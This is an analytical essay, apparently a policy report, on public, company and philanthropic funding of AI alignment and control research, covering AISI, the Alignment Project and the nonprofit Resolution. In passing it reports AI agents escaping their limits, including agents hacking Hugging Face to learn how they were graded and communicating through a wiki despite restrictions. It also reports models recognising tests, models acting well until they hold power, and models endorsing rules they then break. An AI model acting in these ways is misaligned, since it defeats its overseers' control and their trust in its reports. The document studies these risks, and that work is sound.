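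Anthropic added that research alone was not enough, because somebody also has to build the results into real systems quickly. Anthropic's Sam Bowman later made a similar argument in *The Checklist* (2024), writing that the company's safety work depended largely on its access to frontier technology, which it could lose through a shortage of computing power or a failed training run. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also warns that many of its goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy need large efforts across the whole company. A government scientist can study how weights might leave a company's servers, but only the company can reorganise those servers. The companies' advantage may grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes AI systems doing more and more of the work of building new ones, which happens inside companies and is hard to observe from outside.

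Companies also have a commercial reason to do the work, since few customers want an agent they can't control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that market forces would drive most of the progress in controlling AI, because poorly controlled systems would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They gave the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo came to lead the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

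The car industry may be an unusually favourable example. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was, and regulators could take away Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted cars with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and market pressure was arguably too weak. A model used only inside a company is more like social media in this respect, because it has no customers who could leave if it resisted correction.

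Anthropic's argument for studying frontier models also doesn't imply that the work should be left to companies. In 2023 the company called for support from "a wide range of public and private actors". Early in 2025 its Alignment Science team published a list of research directions, including many it wanted to see progress on but lacked the capacity to pursue. One proposal on the list is an experiment on scalable oversight. Researchers take a task for which they know the right answers and corrupt the marking in a consistent way. They make sure a model understands the errors, then train it on the corrupted marks while applying an oversight method. Finally, they check the model's work against the right answers to see whether the method stopped it from exploiting the bad marking. The model must be capable enough to understand the errors, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world.

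The same team thought that tests of whether models could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons should take place in secured laboratories, in coordination with governments. Those tests concern misuse more than loss of control, but the company did see an advantage in working with the state on them.

### Irving's change of mind

Geoffrey Irving, who with colleagues proposed debate as an AI safety method in 2018, used to believe that most safety work belonged in companies. When he left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at AISI, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because developers had deeper access to frontier models and could work at a larger scale. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave AISI and start a nonprofit, he called this view "a bad take".

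He still thinks some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full "whitebox" access to the most capable models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and at full scale it takes the computing power of a flagship training run. Whitebox access lets researchers examine a model's weights and internal signals as well as its answers. An experiment on how honesty changes over the training of a company's best model might need both. Researchers can develop much of the theory of oversight without either, and they can often test a monitoring scheme on a model they reach over the internet.

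Irving thinks people inside companies easily come to see their slice of the research as the important one. He attributes this to their rare access, which naturally leads them to choose projects that use it, to shared cultural preferences about good research, and to "a dose of groupthink". Each researcher's choice may be sensible, but together the researchers leave most possible strategies untried, and Irving doubts that the few they pursue will be enough.

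Trying a different strategy could matter more than having better access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company pursues the same strategy, which has a 30% chance of working. An outside group with worse access tries an unrelated strategy with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them works is then 37%. If the outsiders had instead joined the companies' effort and raised its chance to 33%, they would have added three percentage points instead of seven. But this depends on the strategies being unrelated, because a second strategy adds little if it would fail for the same reason as the first.

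In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer some support from the history of the field. They point out that AI researchers have repeatedly crowded around popular ideas and neglected others, including, for decades, the neural networks that underlie all of today's leading models. They also cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But this evidence is about whole fields, so it would apply to state researchers too. A government institute that recruits from the leading companies may also take on their habits, and Irving says he arrived with his own "AI lab blinders on".

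Outsiders may also have better models to study than the companies' argument implies. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the internals of these models, so a whitebox experiment that needs a very good model, but not the newest one, no longer has to happen in a company. However, the comparison covers only cyber skills and released models, and the gap to the companies' internal models is larger.

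Control research gives Irving a more direct example. When AISI started its work on control, no developer was using control safeguards, so the institute's researchers split into two teams, one to build imitation defences and the other to attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their AI systems have done. Irving doesn't claim that AISI's work caused this, and the companies might have built the monitors anyway. But outsiders were doing useful experiments on safeguards before the companies had deployed any.

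Irving is a credible source because he has worked both inside and outside companies and changed his mind. But he was recruiting for AISI when he wrote, and was about to lead an independent research group, so he had an interest in arguing that work outside companies is valuable. He also names none of the neglected strategies, so it is hard to judge how promising they are.

His reply also defends independent research better than it defends state research. He writes that AISI's work is sometimes good because the institute is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. A university or a charity could also be independent and employ talented people. Being part of the government puts AISI's staff close to decisions. In Irving's first days there, for example, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety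 promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. That kind of influence is a reason to have scientists in government, but not every experiment has to happen there.

### A state laboratory for systems people already use

The second objection begins with the fact that governments can count present harms, and so can measure whether spending to reduce them works. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced too many false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. A public laboratory could have tested the tool on records from other hospitals, found the fault and saved lives within months. A laboratory that spends the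 same money studying an AI system nobody has built can't tell whether it has saved anyone, and may be preparing for a problem that never arises. Anthropic gave a similar warning in 2023 about research without enough experiments.

Governments also have to justify their spending to people who disagree about the future. Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. When experts can't agree on whether a danger exists, officials have little basis for choosing between research projects and may fund the most alarming proposal.

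Narayanan and Kapoor give this objection its best-known theoretical basis. They view AI as a "normal" technology, one that may transform society as electricity did, but slowly enough for people and institutions to keep control. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. A risk is speculative, in their sense, if the true risk may be zero and further observation or research could settle whether it is zero.

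In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but only because they had not measured its path well enough, and more measurements resolved the question. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is uncertain mostly about how events will unfold, and more observation would probably not help much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that dangerous behaviour in AI systems should show up early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Organisations normally give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail while the stakes are low. An AI system that deliberately behaves well until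 it has power would get around this check, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with testing and better tools for looking inside models.

They are just as sceptical of attempts to quantify the danger. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player from the rules of the game, but nobody has comparable records or rules for an AI catastrophe. Estimates therefore differ, often by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for calculations like Jones's, whose results depend heavily on the assumed risk.

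These arguments support research on present systems, but they are a weaker case against research on future ones than they first seem. If observation can settle whether a risk is real, it is worth paying for, as it was with the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor in fact recommended more public funding for research on AI risks, with much of it going to neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They called research funding an area where "compromise is healthy".

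*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues mainly against restrictions. It describes three features of measures that need unusually strong justification: they restrict people because of harms that have not happened yet, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. A research budget also anticipates harm, but it restricts nobody and normally goes through the legislature. By this test, it needs much less justification than a ban on releasing a model.

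Kapoor and Narayanan do want governments to help test existing systems. In May 2026, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had written the program or copied parts of it from the internet. The five called on academics, nonprofits and governments to run such tests more rigorously. A state laboratory that ran them would learn about autonomy, which also matters for loss of control, without making assumptions about unbuilt systems.

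The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to giving a class of speculative risks low priority and to putting off preparation until a danger is immediate. The second objection is hard to dismiss because research takes time. If a safeguard takes five years to develop and the danger arrives in three, a government that waits for proof will start too late.

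Irving answers the objection in *Reflections on AISI*, which describes risks ranging from those already here to those that are only "maybe". He hopes people find the wisdom to work on both. Developers already have safeguards against people who try to use a model to make biological weapons, and they agree on the details of the threat, so AISI can test those safeguards. People disagree about whether loss of control is plausible and what it would look like, so researchers have to imagine both the threat and the defences. Alignment is even harder to define. This explains why some of AISI's research looks speculative next to ordinary product testing, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on each.

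### How the 2026 incidents changed the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their view after agents escaped their limits at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. In other incidents, agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository.

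In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. They had also given too little weight to how uneven AI abilities are, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

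The first of these mistakes weakens the paperclip argument, which relies on customers and employers giving a system more responsibility only as it earns their trust. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, and nobody had chosen to give them access to anything important. The second mistake weakens the idea that market pressure will make companies keep their systems under control, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment and still did not take adequate precautions.

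Kapoor and Narayanan now want investment in better methods for controlling increasingly capable agents, in turning known methods into usable tools, and in organisational changes so that companies use them. They still differ from much of the AI safety community in thinking that extra money would do more good for control than for alignment, and that governments should defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, instead of treating every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe. But research on controlling agents stronger than today's is a large part of the work of AISI's autonomous systems team. The dispute has therefore moved from whether to study loss of control towards which parts of it to study.

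The incidents also gave the sceptics some support. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, so the failure came from a company not using existing knowledge, and more research would not have helped. They also argue that agents revealed their bad behaviour while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, as one would expect if problems appear gradually. This is only partly reassuring, though, because people only learn about the incidents that agents fail to hide.

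In July, Narayanan (2026) had already written in *What will be left for us to work on?* that he considers the whole framework correct unless some break with the past occurs, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. AISI's directors, who worry that AI-led development could outpace human oversight, consider it much more pressing. Much of their disagreement with Narayanan about future systems is therefore about how fast AI can take over AI research, and how much that would change the outside world.

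### A competing use for AISI's staff

Some recent criticism of AISI is about what else it could be doing, however large the risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but think it relies too heavily on testing models before release, which it can do only while companies cooperate. They want AISI to help build a British industry that checks AI systems for customers. The British government estimated in 2025 that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's common standard, and the institute could help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure.

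They also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. AISI already funds research through the Alignment Project, so the criticism applies to its current work. Scientists who judge grant proposals have less time to test models or write standards, and it is hard to hire more scientists of the same quality.

But Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to work on more than present products. They propose that AISI and ARIA develop a research agenda on one or more "big bets", such as technology for verifying what AI developers are doing, or a way to identify agents and trace their actions. Both still require research, and both could help people keep control of more capable systems. Their proposals compete with AISI's alignment work for the same staff, but rest on the same premise that a state institute should prepare for future AI systems.

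### Leaks and faster capabilities

A narrower worry is that research on dangerous autonomy could help create it. To find out whether an agent could work for days without supervision, testers have to build tasks that let it try, then get the best performance they can from it. Someone who stole the results could use them to improve another agent. Publishing a test could have a similar effect, because every developer could then try to raise its score. And as Dai warned, even a successful safeguard could make a company willing to release a stronger model sooner.

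Safety research has had commercial by-products before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It makes models more helpful as well as less harmful, which makes them easier to sell. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that researchers often argued about whether developing this technique was really safety research. The company believed it was, because later safety methods built on it. It also accepted the general danger of advancing capabilities, and said that it mostly didn't publish its capabilities research for that reason. It had trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

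A state laboratory differs from a company in several ways that reduce the danger. It has no model to sell, so it doesn't turn by-products of its research into products. It mostly tests models that companies have already trained, and those companies have usually learned more about making them capable than the testers will. It can also run tests on mock networks and keep sensitive results secret, as AISI does with some of its work.

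None of this removes the problem. A method that the leading companies already know could still help a weaker developer or a hostile state, and each additional laboratory with access to a model is another place it could be stolen from. Governments may also want autonomous agents for their own armed forces and intelligence agencies, so a state laboratory could come under pressure to hand over what it learns. Secrecy would limit the research's benefit, because safety knowledge is a public good only if others can use it. A reasonable compromise is to publish methods for detecting and limiting dangerous behaviour more freely than methods for producing it, though some research will yield both kinds.

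### Premises that evidence can test

Several of the disagreements concern facts that researchers could investigate:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Useful safety research needs the most capable models. | Companies repeat findings from weaker or open models on their best models, and the findings hold. |
| Companies pursue too few safety strategies. | A survey of their projects, including unpublished ones, finds as much variety as among outside groups. |
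| The need to sell controllable agents makes companies careful enough. | Incidents occur that known precautions would have prevented. |
| Dangerous behaviour appears in mild forms first. | A model behaves well in low-stakes work and then causes serious harm, or abilities jump sharply between models. |
| State research speeds up dangerous capabilities. | AI systems improve no faster on abilities that state laboratories publicly test than on similar abilities that they don't. |

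The third premise already looks weak after the Hugging Face hack. The fourth is the most dangerous to test by waiting, because the clearest evidence against it could be a disaster. Researchers can look for warning signs more safely by checking whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

Even if researchers settled all five disagreements, others would remain. A patient whose sepsis goes undetected today has a claim on public money, and so do people who might die in a catastrophe that may never happen. Better evidence can change estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, but voters and ministers still have to decide how certain they want to be before they pay to prevent it.

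## The case for public grants to independent researchers

A government can fund research on AI systems more capable than today's products and leave most of the work to universities and nonprofits. Arrow's economic argument concerns who pays for research, so it doesn't require the government to do the research itself.

Grants let a government fund people it couldn't hire. An economics professor at Yale is unlikely to join the British civil service, but may well spend two years on an AI problem if somebody pays for research assistants. Grants also let the government back many strategies at once, which matters if Irving is right that companies pursue too few. But outside teams usually get less access to frontier models than company staff, and officials can't easily redirect a project once it has started.

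### The Alignment Project

Britain has tried this through the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs, which launched on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital for ideas that could become businesses. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic.

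The UK's AI alignment fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

UK AISI's fund is meant for research on AI systems more capable than today's products, which AISI describes as "future models more powerful than any we have today". *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for applicants. The first, control research, is how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to. The second, alignment research, is how to design systems that don't try. AISI divided both questions by discipline so that complexity theorists or psychologists, for example, could find problems in their own fields.

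UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then new backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government, had raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project. The winners work in eight countries and in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

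About one applicant in thirteen won a grant. The 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and then turned down are better evidence of unmet demand than this success rate, because their outlines had already passed a quality review. Other rejected applicants may not have deserved a grant, since a generous new fund attracts weak proposals as well as good ones.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. In March, AISI still expected to hold it, according to its website. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed, which left any researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal with nowhere to send it. AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes.

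### Four of the funded projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a safe-by-design AI system called Scientist AI. It is studying how a model can judge whether information is reliable and how people can inspect the model's reasoning. One part of the system tracks where web data came from, so that the model can tell facts from opinions. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a verifier checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, hoping that a system without goals will have no reason to deceive.

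The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying which rules and incentives would make AI systems behave well once they are in use. They build mathematical models of how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and of what it should remember. Unlike people, AI systems can be built to forget. For example, a negotiating agent that forgot its client's highest price after each deal couldn't reveal it in the next one.

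Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Today's optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative based on the physics of systems that conserve energy. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, but it had performed worse than standard optimisers on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) identified symmetries in the network as a reason for this and found a simple change that overcomes it. That paper came out in January, before AISI announced the grants, so it can't be credited to the fund. The Stanford team will use the grant to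 test the method at larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions.

The fourth project is closer to present systems. Three research groups at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying models' ability to detect when they are being tested, which AISI found in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), the grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years. They will build datasets and tools for measuring this ability, try ways of reducing it, and release the results as open source.

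The Stanford and economics projects are basic research of the kind Nelson had in mind. They might change how everyone trains or manages AI systems, or they might lead nowhere, and a company could hardly justify either to its shareholders. A company could more plausibly run the Tübingen project, because a model that recognises tests makes the company's own checks less reliable. Even so, the project's results will be public, which helps other developers and AISI.

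### An early result

The Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving helped fund *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which has already cast doubt on a method that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published work on. The method is to train a model on many documents about how it should behave before it learns to act as an assistant, in the hope that it will absorb the principles and apply them in situations that later training doesn't cover.

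The experiment used an invented world in which a model sends ships to trade. Baines and colleagues first gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained each model on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the motives conflicted. The model given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

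They then repeated the last stage of training, except that the dispatcher put profit ahead of the charter in 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%). The model's rate of following the charter fell to 13%. When the researchers asked the two versions about the charter, both endorsed it about equally, so a tester who relied on conversation would have missed the difference.

In another test, the later training covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The documents helped, but not reliably, and they helped less when they described those two rules without showing any dispatcher applying them. This is a serious limit for anyone who hopes to align future systems this way, because people can't demonstrate correct behaviour in situations they haven't foreseen.

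Companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might not match what frontier developers do, and their models had at most 110 billion parameters, or individual weights. Even so, this is useful work for an outside group, because a company gains little by publishing evidence that a method it has promoted breaks easily.

It is too early to judge the fund as a whole. AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so some of the grants will run into 2028, and theoretical work may take longer than that to prove useful.

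### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Amazon promised up to £5 million in computing credits. The government gave no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft when it announced their support. Companies therefore provide a substantial part of the fund's resources, although its purpose is to pay for research they neglect.

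*Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why OpenAI contributed. The company thinks that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants someone to work on ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on stronger systems. OpenAI's view is close to Irving's, although it is one of the companies he was criticising.

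OpenAI added that its money would let AISI fund more of the vetted proposals but would not influence which projects were selected. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects. The timing supports OpenAI's claim, since experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when it joined. Anthropic and Amazon had been backers from the start.

AISI also set rules to guard against poor funding choices. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria that every proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and a team likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a scientist AISI assigned to them. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, so that nobody scored one they had helped write. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025),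 reviewers took conflicts of interest into account from the first stage, and a selection board made the final decisions.

The weak point is another rule, which lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. AISI didn't specify how much weight these scores would carry. In principle, a company could give a low score to a project likely to embarrass it. The fund has more than a dozen backers, so others might still pay for the project, and the fund did support a study that was unwelcome to the promoters of alignment midtraining. But one such study isn't enough to infer how many others were rejected. AISI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how often a funder's own scores changed a decision.

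Three of the fund's advisers have ties to AI companies or a grant winner. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while the panel and the selection board choose the projects. ARIA, one of the public backers, had a similar overlap because its chair, Matt Clifford, also had a job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that nobody had accused him of impropriety, and that both organisations said their separation between his two roles had held. In such a small field, a government that excluded everyone with a tie to a company or a likely applicant would have few experts left to ask.

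Company funding shows that companies will pay for some independent safety research, but they may still pay too little. Each company would rather another paid for the research, and a shared fund lets them split the cost. OpenAI's contribution is about what one would expect from a company that values the research but gets only part of the benefit.

It matters more whether the funded projects would have happened anyway. Another AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers grants of up to £200,000, and its applicants should propose research that would not otherwise occur, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test. Many of its projects look neglected, but their selection doesn't show that they were.

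Publication terms also affect how much the public gets for its money. Grantees own what they discover, but they give the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AISI sets publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and work backed by venture capital may face commercial limits. If an investor keeps a discovery private, it is no longer a public good, even if public officials helped select the work.

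### Resolution

In 2026 Irving left AISI to start Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent. Two members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, are also founders. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The other four founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, California, and aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had almost 30 staff.

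Resolution combines mathematical theory with experiments, and plans to automate much of the work. Its founders considered joining a company, which would have made it easier to get access to models and keep them secure. They said they stayed independent because their research may show that alignment is harder than people hope, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also expect that a researcher with unusual plans who joined a company would be drawn into the same few strategies that Irving criticised, because urgent work is hard to resist.

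Neither reason explains why they left the government, since AISI doesn't belong to a company either. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, that AISI was his favourite job to date, and that he would continue to advise it. He said its friction with the rest of government had in many ways lessened over time, and he invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

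Resolution had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quickly awarded it $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
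| Money | £27 million (about $36 million) | $160 million, of which $108 million is firm |
| Who gets it | 60 projects in eight countries | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Who pays | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | One philanthropic funder |
| Time to a decision | Just over five months from the deadline to the public announcement | Six weeks from the first conversation |

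A single donor committed more to Resolution, a new nonprofit, than a coalition of governments and companies had raised for the 60 teams in the Alignment Project's first round. The firm part of Resolution's grant is three times the size of that round. The full amount is more than four times the size of the round and about twice AISI's estimated yearly budget. These comparisons are rough, because Resolution's money may have to last for several years and the Alignment Project's figure may include computing credits.

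### A new field or a lost team

Resolution's founding could mean that state work helped start an independent field. Irving came to support independent research while working at AISI. Resolution's founders say they joined forces largely because of how AISI's alignment team had worked with Timaeus. The Alignment Project also showed AISI's staff more than 800 research ideas, which was useful preparation for people who would soon choose a range of projects of their own. However, the state did not create the field from nothing, since Timaeus already existed and Coefficient Giving had funded alignment research for years.

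It could also mean that the government couldn't keep the people it needed. Within months of the first awards, AISI lost its chief scientist, the person who ran strategy and operations for its largest alignment fund, and several other researchers. Between March and August, it also dropped the second round that the government had promised. The departures may not have caused this, since a budget decision would explain it just as well. But it is hard to repeat a grant programme when some of the people who know it best have left.

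Irving's account is evidence against the idea that he left because government work had become impossible. But people tend to be polite about an employer they will keep advising, and his family reasons for moving to California don't explain why his colleagues joined him. Resolution's pay, which is well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, may have attracted some of them.

Both interpretations can be true, since universities also train people whom others hire. The next two years should show which matters more. If AISI replaces its senior alignment staff and runs another large round of grants, and many of the 60 teams continue after their grants end, the departures will look like a normal part of building a field. If the posts stay empty and the teams return to their old subjects, the British government will mostly have trained staff for a nonprofit in California.

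Even then, Britain could still benefit from the research, because Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking for results that could be misused. A theorem proved in Berkeley would help AISI as much as one proved in Britain. The more direct loss would be advice. Ministers can ask a scientist in their own department to read a company's safety claims that afternoon, but they can't count on an adviser in California, who has other work, to do the same.

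### Whether philanthropy can replace the state

A finance minister may reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for this kind of research if a donor can give $160 million in six weeks. Philanthropists can move faster than governments, accept a higher chance of failure and offer better salaries. More of their money may be coming. Resolution expects large sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is another new nonprofit, whose founders want to do for AI safety what precise definitions and proofs did for cryptography.

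The value of that expected money would depend on the success of the companies whose systems the researchers study. If a serious accident caused AI shares to fall, the money for safety research would shrink just when people wanted more of it. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares could also lose a great deal if researchers persuaded governments to slow development. They might fund such work anyway, but a government that relied on them would have the same problem the Alignment Project has with company money, on a larger scale.

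Resolution's present funding is less exposed to that problem but depends more on the decisions of one donor. Coefficient Giving works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It can afford the grant. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put its commitments to one set of global health programmes at $4.5 billion over three years, about 28 times the size of the grant. But a funder with that many other good uses for its money can change its priorities.

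If its donor withdrew, Resolution would probably not collapse at once. If it had 60 staff, each costing $500,000 a year including computing (a made-up figure), the unconditional $108 million would last about three and a half years, or less if the planned automation proved expensive. The conditional money is more vulnerable, because Resolution could lose part of it after a slow year of hiring even if the donor remained enthusiastic. Once the money ran out, research directors would have to find new employers for whole teams, and a half-finished theory is hard to hand over. The Alignment Project would lose about a fifth of its funding if OpenAI withdrew. Resolution plans to find other funders once it has results to show them.

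Public money isn't dependable either. The Alignment Project's second round disappeared within six months of the government's promise, and ministers change more often than foundations do. Having both public and private funding is safer, because an election and a donor's change of mind are unlikely to coincide.

Public and private funders can also raise more money together than either would alone. The Alignment Project launched with £15 million and attracted another £12 million in seven months. Some of that £12 million might have gone to safety research anyway. But a company or small foundation that can't judge a proposal in complexity theory could rely on AISI's reviewers, and few private donors could have assembled a coalition of four companies and public bodies from three countries.

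A government that wants its grants to add something should therefore look for gaps left by the large donors. One is support for young researchers. Resolution's founders plan to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need a lot of mentoring, and they worry that this will leave fewer opportunities for the young. The Alignment Project's first round didn't fill that gap well. It could pay for a doctoral student's work on a project, but not for a full four-year doctorate, and its rules excluded spending on training. It paid monthly in arrears, which suits a university better than a new group with no savings. Longer fellowships for people at the start of their careers would cost far less than another organisation like Resolution, and would add to the small supply of researchers whom AISI, the companies and the nonprofits are all trying to hire.

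## Whether companies leave this research undone

Economic theory predicts that companies will neglect safety research that doesn't help their next release. Their record only partly fits this prediction. From 2022 to mid-2024, the three leading companies published almost nothing on limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. By autumn 2026 one of them, OpenAI, had halted training twice while it strengthened its monitoring and containment. But it did so after its own agents had escaped their limits, and some problems have not yet forced any company to act.

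### What three companies published

The most detailed count of companies' safety papers is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024). They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They searched the companies' websites, and also looked for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

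| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model's weights represent) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (fundamentally safer ways to build AI) | 2 | 3% |
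| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

The first two areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Nine are on power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, model organisms, multi-agent safety, or control, which are arguably the areas closest to loss of control.

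The largest category also includes research that looks beyond existing products, such as debate and experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Delaney and colleagues judged debate too undeveloped to help with the systems then in use. The count doesn't show how many of the 31 papers were research of this kind.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is also too low. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. Papers from this work fell outside the count because, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

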